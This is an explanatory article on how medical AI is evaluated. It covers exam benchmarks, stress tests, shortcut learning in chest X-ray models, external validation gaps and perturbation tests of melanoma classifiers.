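# Stress-testing medical AI: performance under real clinical conditions and in controlled demonstrations

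## Controlled demonstrations, stress tests and the terms used to compare them

Medical AI is software that reads scans, predicts which patients will get worse or answers clinical questions. Developers usually test it first in a *controlled demonstration*, a test on selected, complete and clean cases under conditions the tester sets. A *stress test* changes the inputs or conditions in a known way and measures how the system's behaviour changes. A researcher might blur the scans, delete a symptom from the history or let a confused patient type the input. Systems that score very well on clean cases often do worse on cases more like those in a clinic.

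The best-known clean cases come from licensing exams for doctors. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The best program tested got 36.7% of the English questions right. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026) gave 500 MedQA questions to three frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose text programs of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 90.2%, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. By September 2026, OpenEvidence, a company that makes an AI reference tool for clinicians, had announced a perfect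 score for its Darwin model, the first ever according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). The company ran that test itself, on 660 questions, and three rival models scored 99.1% or higher, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*.

Jin and colleagues print one of these questions, about a 27-year-old man with pain on urination. The text gives his temperature and pulse, the white blood cells in his urine, the negative culture, and the unprotected sex he had on a recent trip to Cancun. It then lists four possible causes, including the correct one, *Chlamydia trachomatis*. A model answering the question doesn't have to take the history, draw out sensitive information, order the tests, record the results or come up with the diagnosis unprompted. These tasks make up most of the work in a clinic, and a score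 of 97% is no evidence that a model can do them.

The same worry applies to different kinds of system. An image classifier sorts pictures into categories, such as mammograms with and without signs of cancer. A risk model uses health records or monitoring data to estimate the probability of an event. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes one that used vital signs from wearable devices to predict deterioration up to 8 to 24 hours before the hospital's standard alerts. Language models take text and return text, and both clinicians and patients use them. Handler cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies in which nearly half tested models on exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

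### The vocabulary of a stress test

The printed case of the man with painful urination is a *clinical vignette*, a short written patient case used as a test item. A *perturbation* is one known change to the vignette, such as deleting the sentence about Cancun or reordering the four options.

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which a perturbation changes the system's answer, in either direction. Suppose a model answers 100 vignettes, and reordering the options turns six right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. Accuracy drops by only one point, but the flip rate is 11%, which would matter to a doctor relying on the model.

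If the model answers in its own words, someone has to decide whether "probably a sexually transmitted infection, take a swab" counts as a correct answer when the diagnosis is chlamydia. An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) that does this grading in place of a person.

Without the sentence about Cancun, the sensible reply might be to ask the man about his recent partners. This is a form of *abstention*, which covers declining to answer, asking for more information and referring the case to a person. Multiple-choice tests have no option for abstention, so it counts as a wrong answer. A tool can also abstain too often. UpToDate Expert AI, another reference tool for clinicians, refused 19% of the real clinical questions that Vishwanath and colleagues put to it.

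An *ungradable input* is an image or record too poor for the system to return a result, such as a retinal photograph too dark to show the blood vessels. *Under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the case requires, as when a chatbot tells someone with crushing chest pain to book an appointment next week.

The remaining terms concern where test cases come from. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to develop or test a system and the cases it handles in use, as when a skin classifier trained on specialists' photographs is given phone snapshots. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but is medically irrelevant to it. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model can predict pneumonia from the label that machine prints on the film rather than from signs of disease in the lungs. *External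 validation* means testing the finished model on data from a hospital, region or period that its developers did not use to build it. Testing at a second hospital that uses its portable machines differently would expose the pneumonia shortcut.

### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and AUC

For image classifiers and risk models, researchers mostly report four measures. Take an invented screening programme with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease:

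| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| System clears the patient | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, a system flags 90 of the diseased patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, is 90% (90 of 100). Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is also 90% (810 of 900). Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is only 50% (90 of 180).

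Positive predictive value, the share of a system's alarms that are true, depends heavily on how common the disease is. A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 90% on a test set in which half the patients are ill, as a demonstration might use. If the same system keeps those rates in a population where 10 people in 1,000 are ill, it flags 9 of those 10 and also 99 of the 990 healthy people, so about 8% of its alarms are true.

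Most such systems produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a patient counts as flagged. A lower threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (a plot of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold), puts all the thresholds into one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half:

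$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{ill}} > s_{\text{healthy}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{ill}} = s_{\text{healthy}})$$

A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a serious failure can leave it unchanged. If poor lighting lowers every patient's score by 0.2, the order and the AUC stay the same, but a clinic that flags patients at 0.5 now misses every diseased patient whose score would have been between 0.5 and 0.7. A stress test therefore needs to measure sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the clinic uses.

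### From exam question to randomised trial

Tests of medical AI can be ordered roughly from cheap and artificial to slow and realistic. The first is the exam question, which gives a complete history and a list of possible answers. The next is the vignette with a free-text answer. It has no list of answers, but a doctor still wrote the case and chose which facts to include, so the model does not have to find anything out.

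In a test with a simulated patient, the model has to ask for the information it needs. An actor can play the patient, though a second language model is cheaper. *ProMed* (2025), a paper on training models to ask better questions, uses a "patient" model that has a fixed list of facts, answers only from that list and otherwise replies that it does not know. The "doctor" model may ask one question per turn, up to ten, and must then give a final answer. This is a real improvement on the vignette, but the simulated patient is accurate and concise, and few real patients are both. The set-up leaves out patients who forget, contradict themselves or misunderstand the question.

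Retrospective records come from real patients whose care is over, and they contain the gaps, abbreviations and contradictions of real charts. But they include only the tests that clinicians ordered, and nobody acts on the system's output. A researcher can also give the system a note written after the clinical decision, which makes the task easier than it was on the ward.

In a *silent trial*, the system runs on current patients' data, but the staff treating them don't see its output. For example, a sepsis model might score every inpatient hourly for three months, after which researchers compare the logged scores with which patients developed sepsis. Late laboratory results and broken data feeds first appear at this stage. Because staff never see the output, the trial can't measure how they would have responded to an alarm.

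A randomised trial can show whether a system changes outcomes, because chance decides which patients or clinicians get it and researchers compare what happens to the two groups. Trials take time, however, and Handler notes that newer models had already superseded many of those in the 2025 studies her article covers. A trial also tests only one version in one group of clinics, and it needs a very large number of participants to detect rare harms.

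A study on a higher rung can still be a controlled demonstration, for example if a researcher takes real hospital scans and discards the blurred ones. Many published stress tests are on the bottom rung because exam questions are free and easy to alter.

### HealthBench and MedHELM

OpenAI's HealthBench is one of two newer tests meant to move away from the exam format. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic according to *Medmarks* (2026). A model writes the next reply in each conversation, and an LLM judge scores the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the literature survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

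*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), a *Nature Medicine* paper, criticises HealthBench for rewarding exhaustive, risk-averse answers and for leaving out the back-and-forth that clinicians expect from an assistant. MedHELM is based on the jobs that people in healthcare do. Its developers worked with 29 clinicians to settle on 121 tasks in five categories, from suggesting diagnoses to assigning billing codes, and assembled 37 benchmarks to cover them. Thirteen of the benchmarks are new, and 12 of those use electronic health records. Fourteen of the datasets are private, partly to keep them out of the training data of the models being tested.

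On a scale from 0 to 1, the nine models scored 0.76 to 0.89 for patient communication and 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes. They scored lower for clinical decision support (0.63 to 0.77) and administration (0.53 to 0.63). The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the scores themselves matter less than the differences between types of task, which an exam score alone would have hidden. Some of those differences may come from the scoring. A jury of three language models graded the free-text notes, where partial credit is easy to get, while most of the administrative tasks required an exact match. The jury agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, but that comparison covered only 56 answers.

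MedHELM greatly widens the range of tasks tested. It does not degrade the inputs step by step, and its developers did not systematically assess whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. In 15 of its 22 subcategories, the result comes from a single benchmark.

### A disputed comparison

The study by Vishwanath and colleagues shows how much results can depend on the choice of test. Besides the 500 MedQA questions, they used 500 HealthBench items, and during peer review they added 100 questions that clinicians had typed into a private GPT system at NYU Langone Health in New York. Twelve physicians rated the answers to those questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written each answer.

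| System | MedQA | HealthBench (0–100) | Real queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general-purpose models lead in every column, though not always by much. On MedQA, Claude answered only three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence did. On the real queries, the gap is about a third of a point. OpenEvidence's lowest mark there was for clarity, and the physicians found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or invented facts.

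One peer reviewer thought the first version of the study was fundamentally flawed, for three reasons. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the models could have seen the questions in training. OpenAI made HealthBench, the model that graded it and one of the top performers. The researchers had also typed questions into the clinical tools through a browser but used a programming interface for the general models. The hospital queries answered the first objection well because they had never been public. To address the second, the researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These are also the three general-purpose models in the table, so the HealthBench column is the least trustworthy.

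*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for the study's retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Eric Oermann, who co-wrote the study, stood by its results and disclosures. A second comparison then favored OpenEvidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence and asked 149 physicians to choose between pairs of answers in their own specialty. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate. The researchers had no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed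 finished.

Distribution shift may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, since doctors may bring different questions to a hospital chatbot and to OpenEvidence, and each product may suit the questions it usually gets. It cannot explain all of it, because Feng and colleagues also tried 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence led on those by 14.1 points for accuracy. The earlier study had OpenEvidence 25 points behind GPT-5.2 on the same benchmark. That study used a panel of models to grade answers with a rubric, while Feng and colleagues had physicians compare two answers, tested newer versions of several systems, and accessed OpenEvidence through a programming interface. They leave the separate effects of question source, graders and study design to future work. Neither study followed patients, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, sees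 too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

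## Why performance in a controlled test overstates performance in the clinic

Aidoc sells an AI program that flags suspected neck fractures on scans. Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*, report that it caught about 90% of fractures in one large study and about 55% in a later real-world evaluation. They attribute the drop to a difference between settings, which leaves open what about the settings mattered. The second group of patients may have had subtler fractures, for example, or the program may have relied on some feature of the first hospital's scans.

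### Cases that never reach the test

Researchers building a test set need images that the system can process and diagnoses that experts agree on, so they discard blurred photographs and often scans on which two radiologists disagree. The system tends to make the most mistakes on these cases. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clear cases and 70% of ambiguous ones, and 15% of a clinic's patients are ambiguous cases. Its accuracy would be 95% in a test on clear cases alone, but 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 70%, or about 91%, in the clinic. The error rate would be almost 9% in the clinic, compared with 5% in the test.

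A rule that sounds purely technical can have the same effect. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Following published advice, they used only frontal X-rays of upright patients. Patients often lie down for X-rays because they are too ill to stand, so the rule probably excluded many of the sickest.

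In a clinic, staff have to decide what to do with patients whose images the system rejects, as nurses in Thailand found when many of their eye photographs turned out to be ungradable. They can refer all of those patients to a specialist or send them home. A test that excludes the rejected images does not measure the consequences of either choice.

### Prevalence and severity

Researchers need plenty of ill patients to measure sensitivity, so test sets often contain far more disease than a clinic sees. This inflates positive predictive value. If *p* is the prevalence, the share of patients who are ill, the value is:

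$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

When half the patients tested are ill, 90% of the positive results from a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity are correct (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05)). In a screening clinic where 2% of patients are ill, 15.5% of the same system's positive results are correct (0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098)).

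Now suppose that 20% of the clinic's images are ungradable and the clinic refers all of those patients. Out of 10,000 patients, 200 are ill. If bad images are equally common among the ill and the healthy, the numbers are:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradable image, flagged | 144 | 784 | 928 |
| Gradable image, cleared | 16 | 7,056 | 7,072 |
| Ungradable image, referred | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
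| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The clinic refers 2,928 people (928 + 2,000), of whom 184 (144 + 40) are ill. That is about 6.3%, compared with 90% of flagged patients in the demonstration.

The assumed number of ill patients with ungradable images makes little difference. If it were 80 of the 200 instead of 40, the predictive value would rise only to about 6.5%. The clinic could avoid the extra referrals by sending everyone with an ungradable image home. Under the original assumption of 40, the predictive value would then return to 15.5%, but the clinic would catch only 144 of the 200 ill patients, a sensitivity of 72%.

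In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia. They then tested it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% were positive. At each hospital they set the threshold so that the network caught 95% of cases. The positive predictive value was 48% at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at the NIH. Specificity also fell, from 43% to 17.5%, but the lower prevalence caused most of the drop in predictive value. If specificity had stayed at 43%, the predictive value at the NIH would still have been only 2%.

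Even these figures overstate how well the network would perform in a clinic, because a clinic can't set its threshold that way without already knowing which patients are ill. It would have to use a threshold from the hospital where the developers built the model. Zech and colleagues also checked calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the actual rate of disease. The ideal slope on their plots is 1, but the Mount Sinai network's slope on NIH films was 0.047, so a threshold that suited Mount Sinai would have made little sense at the NIH.

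A system's sensitivity and specificity also depend on which patients it is tested on. Large tumours are easier to see than small ones, so sensitivity is higher on a test set full of advanced disease than in a clinic that sees people early. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compares four common types of neural network on two sets of children's X-rays, a public one from Guangzhou and one from a hospital in Hainan. One network's score for viral pneumonia, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.32 lower on the Hainan X-rays. The Hainan hospital also used laboratory and clinical evidence to settle each diagnosis, so some of that difference may come from stricter labels rather than harder cases.

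### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, better known for what it showed about shortcuts, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the NIH and a hospital network in Indiana. A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH films reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same two places. This appeared to be a clear improvement on models trained at a single hospital, which scored 0.802 (Mount Sinai) and 0.750 (NIH) on their own hospital's films.

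Most of the improvement came from telling the hospitals apart. The joint network had an AUC of 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Ignoring the images and ranking each patient only by the pneumonia rate of the hospital the film came from gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

The definition of AUC explains how a model can score so well without using the lung image. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen film with pneumonia above a randomly chosen film without it, counting ties as half. Across the two collections, 91.5% of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, against 20.1% of the films without it. The hospital-only model ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, incorrectly if the hospitals are reversed, and as a tie if both films are from the same hospital. Its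 AUC is therefore (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2, or about 0.86.

A network can use this shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the film. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the films from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. Technicians place a small metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and the marker's style revealed the hospital. Hiding the marker would not have been enough, because when the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

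The researchers varied the strength of the shortcut to test whether networks use it. They built five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new films from both hospitals | AUC on Indiana films |
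|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Networks that did better at the hospitals that supplied their training data did worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence, because the researchers changed the shortcut while holding the overall disease rate constant. The rise in the middle column is more certain than the fall in the last one, because Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia and its margins of error are wide.

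Developing a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 films. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the films by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so the make of the machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

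#### The COVID-19 detectors

Two years later, researchers were publishing networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. Many had taken their positive films from one source and their negative films from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical data set of this kind, with 408 positive films from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH hospital that Zech's group had used. Their network lost half its predictive performance when they tested it on films from the Valencia region of Spain.

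They then trained networks on the Spanish films, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from a single region. These networks also did well on the Spanish data and badly on the other set.

The drop in performance could simply have meant that the Spanish cases were harder. People writing a journal article choose figures that show the disease clearly, while the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory test, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish films, counting as positive only those on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Performance still dropped, and it also dropped when they used much simpler models.

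Their most direct test was to edit the films. They swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative image. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive films, also raised the odds.

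DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of disease. They inferred this, rather than measuring it directly, from the half of its performance that the network lost in Spain and from evidence that some shortcuts would still work there. For instance, a network can identify a patient's sex from an X-ray about as well at a new hospital as at the old one. If more men than women test positive at both hospitals, using sex as a cue makes the network more accurate at both without detecting signs of pneumonia.

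External validation can't catch a shortcut that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by putting a tube in the chest. In the NIH collection, many films labelled with pneumothorax also show the tube. A model that relies on the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and doesn't have a tube yet.

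Some researchers have since tried to eliminate the shortcuts by removing everything except the lungs from the image. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux did this before classifying films as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal. Their heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output, highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but Bassi and Attux still found signs of bias from the data set. This fits with Zech's finding that most regions of a film carry traces of the hospital. Because the lung region contains traces of the scanner as well as of the disease, a heat map that highlights it doesn't show which of the two affected the output. This is a reason for caution about DeGrave's proposal to require explanation methods of this kind before clinical use.

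### Models that tie on the test set

Shortcuts come from the data, while a related problem, *underspecification*, comes from the way developers choose a model. They train a network and keep it if it scores well on held-out cases. But many networks can reach the same score, some by relying on the lungs and others by relying partly on the scanner, so developers can't use the score to choose between them. The network they get may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers the software uses to start training.

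In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained, among other systems, several classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The classifiers did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied much more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

A hospital that has tested a model on its own patients would have to repeat the test whenever the company retrains the model, even with the same code and data. The new version could match the old one on the company's test set and still do worse at the hospital.

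### Exam questions in the training data

Language models are trained on huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, which may include public exam questions and their answers. A model trained on a question can reproduce the answer without working through the case.

The five systems that Vishwanath and colleagues tested ranked in the same order on the private hospital queries as on MedQA, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain which system came first. The two tests use different scales, so comparing them can't show how much leaks inflate the scores.

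### Missing local context

The last cause is information that the system never gets. Marinka Zitnik and colleagues, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, discuss *contextual errors*, which are answers that look reasonable but don't fit the specialty, the place or the patient's circumstances. An exam question about a patient with back pain and weak legs might have "urgent MRI" as the correct answer. At a rural clinic four hours from the nearest scanner, that answer is still correct, but the doctor also has to decide whether to send the patient now, by what transport, and what to do in the meantime.

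X-ray classifiers have the same limitation. Zech and colleagues point out that an abnormal film is not enough to diagnose pneumonia, because the patient must also have symptoms that fit. Their networks received only the film. Even a network that read every film perfectly would have no information about the patient's cough, fever or history, and more training on films would not provide it.

### How large the gap is

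*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms and found that 70 of the algorithms (81%) did at least slightly worse on external data than on the developers' own data. The loss was 0.05 or more on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, and 0.10 or more for 21.

Of the 70 algorithms behind the headline figure, 28 lost less than 0.05 in AUC. Ridley reports in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* that 46.5% of all the algorithms reviewed changed little in either direction and just under 5% improved by 0.05 or more. About half lost a noticeable amount, and a quarter lost a lot. The imbalance between losses and gains is far too large to be due to chance alone, which would have produced about as many of each.

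Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with a larger or smaller loss, so a reader can't tell from a paper's design how well its algorithm will perform elsewhere. The studies varied widely in quality and subject, and Yu and colleagues note that the external data sets were usually smaller and that publication bias is possible. Only three of the 83 studies collected any of their data prospectively. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, an older and larger review, covers 535 studies from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 that allowed a comparison, performance also fell at external validation, by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

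Both reviews could include only algorithms that somebody had tested externally. South Korean researchers found that just 6% of the radiology AI studies they reviewed included external testing, according to AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation*. Developers who expect a bad result have little reason to run such a test, so the true gap may well be larger than the reviews found.

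For a clinic, the loss of accuracy may matter less than whether the system is still as accurate as its clinicians. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies, with 209,772 patients, of systems that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. It compared the AI's accuracy with clinicians' on the same cases, and separated studies done in the country or city where the developers built the system from studies done elsewhere.

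| | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% |
| Where the system was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% |

The AI's lead of 5.6 points over clinicians disappears outside the development setting. The AI systems scored almost nine points lower there, but the two rows come from different studies with different patients, so the difference is not a measured drop in any one system's performance. Clinicians scored about the same in both rows, which is some evidence that the cases elsewhere were not much harder for a doctor.

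The 2.2-point deficit elsewhere could easily be due to chance (P = 0.45). Chen, Li and Lin conclude that the systems still work at a human level in new places and could be useful where specialists are scarce. They may be right, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI and clinicians perform equally well. In lower-middle-income countries the AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%, and even that 5.5-point gap was not statistically significant, mostly because there was so little data. They also excluded 339 of the 510 studies they found because the reports lacked performance or patient data. Their search ended in January 2024, so their results are weak evidence about today's language models.

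Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 1,046 head-to-head comparisons between language models and humans. The models did better in 33% of them, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and on the level of training. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample size below 30.

### Models that hold up, and clinicians on unfamiliar cases

Some systems lose little or no performance on outside data. In two of the five comparisons that Zech and colleagues made between a network's home data and outside data, the difference was not statistically significant. Both involved data from Indiana, which included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a real loss would have been easy to miss. Better evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, which found a pooled AUC of 0.93 in studies that tested on the developers' own data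 and 0.90 in studies that used external data. Sensitivity was lower in the external group (83% against 89%) and specificity was slightly higher. The comparison is loose because the two groups were largely separate sets of results, but it shows no sign of a large drop in performance.

Systems sometimes do better on external data, but this is not always good news, because an easy external data set amounts to another controlled demonstration. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, quotes Yu's group, which found that a public collection of breast ultrasound images used as one external test contained "very straightforward examples".

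Chen, Li and Lin can't tell us whether doctors would do any better than the AI if they also had to change hospitals. In their analysis, "elsewhere" means a place that was new to the AI, but the clinicians in those studies may have worked there for years. A fair test would move both, for example by having radiologists from New York read films from Indiana alongside a network trained in New York.

Doctors do badly on rare and complicated cases. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. Low scores on unusually hard cases are only indirect evidence of how performance changes between a controlled test and the clinic. But they do mean an AI system should be compared with doctors on the same cases, where doctors may score far below 90%.

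A model can perform well on data from another hospital and still give unreliable results when images vary in ordinary ways. In 2022, researchers at the University of Maryland tested a program that estimates children's bone age from X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), the program performed well on external data but gave inconsistent estimates when the researchers made simple changes to the images, of a kind common in clinics. Some of the errors were large enough to affect a patient's care.

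## Stress tests with degraded images and faulty records

The University of Maryland researchers who altered children's hand X-rays already knew that the bone-age program did well on external data. Their stress test also let them isolate the effect of each alteration, because they could compare every altered X-ray with the original. If the program's estimate changes after someone rotates an X-ray by a few degrees, the rotation caused the change, since both images show the same hand. A drop in accuracy at a second hospital is much harder to trace to one cause.

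### Altering an image in known steps

The tester starts with a fault that occurs in practice. Skin photographs are sometimes blurred or badly lit, X-rays are sometimes rotated, and scanners from different manufacturers process the same signal differently. Pathology laboratories dye slices of tissue before scanning them, and a stronger dye shifts every colour in the image.

The next step is to apply the fault at several strengths. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam et al., 2023) used five kinds of perturbation at six strengths each and compared the effects on different groups of patients. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of melanomas in sharp photographs, 89% with slight blur, 87% with moderate blur and 55% with heavy blur. Testing only slight blur would suggest that blur is harmless, while testing only heavy blur would suggest that the classifier is useless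 on anything out of focus. With all four results, a clinic could use the classifier and have software reject the heavily blurred photographs.

The tester then compares the system's answer on each altered image with its answer on the clean version and calculates the flip rate, the share of answers that changed. For a skin cancer classifier, it helps to count newly missed melanomas separately from newly flagged harmless moles, because a missed melanoma can kill, while a needless biopsy usually leaves only a small scar.

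These tests assume that the alteration doesn't change the correct diagnosis. Turning a photograph of a mole upside down doesn't change it, but mirroring a chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which is a real finding in a few patients. If a photograph is too blurred for any dermatologist to read, the model should abstain, and if the test forces an answer, that answer will be either wrong or a lucky guess. The severity of the faults should be based on the images the clinic actually gets.

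### Melanoma classifiers

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) built networks that tell melanomas from naevi (ordinary moles), then tried to make them fail. They trained four versions, each an average of five networks, on different mixtures of ordinary photographs and images taken through a dermoscope, a magnifying device for skin. The results below are for the version trained on all the images, but the others behaved similarly.

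The researchers had seven sets of test images. Three were curated for quality, and four were uncurated sets from San Francisco clinics. One of the clinic sets held 101 lesions from consecutive patients whom doctors had referred for teledermatology, in which a dermatologist gives an opinion from photographs. Fourteen American dermatologists judged these lesions without patient history. In earlier work, 157 German dermatologists had rated one of the curated sets and 145 had rated another.

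The network did about as well as the average dermatologist on all three sets. Its AUC was higher on curated images than on clinic images, but the difference could have been due to chance. These results alone would have given a hospital little reason to worry.

Young and colleagues then rotated and mirrored the images and changed their brightness and contrast. They turned the network's probabilities into decisions using the threshold at which it caught as many melanomas as the dermatologists had, which was 20.9% for the teledermatology set. On that set, the network's decision changed between versions of the same image for 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%). Across all the test sets, the alterations led to wrong decisions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions.

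Most alterations barely changed the network's probability, with a median change of 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a change of that size can turn "reassure the patient" into "take a biopsy", because a lesion at 0.200 falls below the threshold and one at 0.214 falls above it. The 15.8% is the share of lesions for which at least one altered version crossed the threshold, not the flip rate for any single alteration. Trying more angles could therefore have raised the figure but not lowered it.

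The result surprised the researchers because they had used the same kinds of alteration in training. Developers routinely use this technique, called data augmentation, so that such changes do not affect a network's predictions. Young and colleagues suggest that it does not fully work because an image can be rotated by infinitely many angles, and training includes only some of them. They also averaged the network's predictions over several altered copies of each test image, but this did not improve AUC.

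#### Confidence and abstention

Before testing, the researchers had calibrated the network with *temperature scaling*, a correction for overconfidence. It divides the network's raw score *z* by a constant *T* before converting the score into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

With *T* = 1, a raw score of 2.2 gives a probability of 90%. With *T* = 2, the same score gives 75%. Developers choose the *T* that best matches confidence to accuracy on a validation set of images held back from training. The correction doesn't change the ranking of patients or the AUC.

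The correction did not carry over to the clinic. Based on the validation images, the network was expected to classify 90.7% of the teledermatology lesions correctly, but it managed only 77.2%, making more than twice as many errors as expected. Young and colleagues advise recalibrating a model on patients from the population it will serve.

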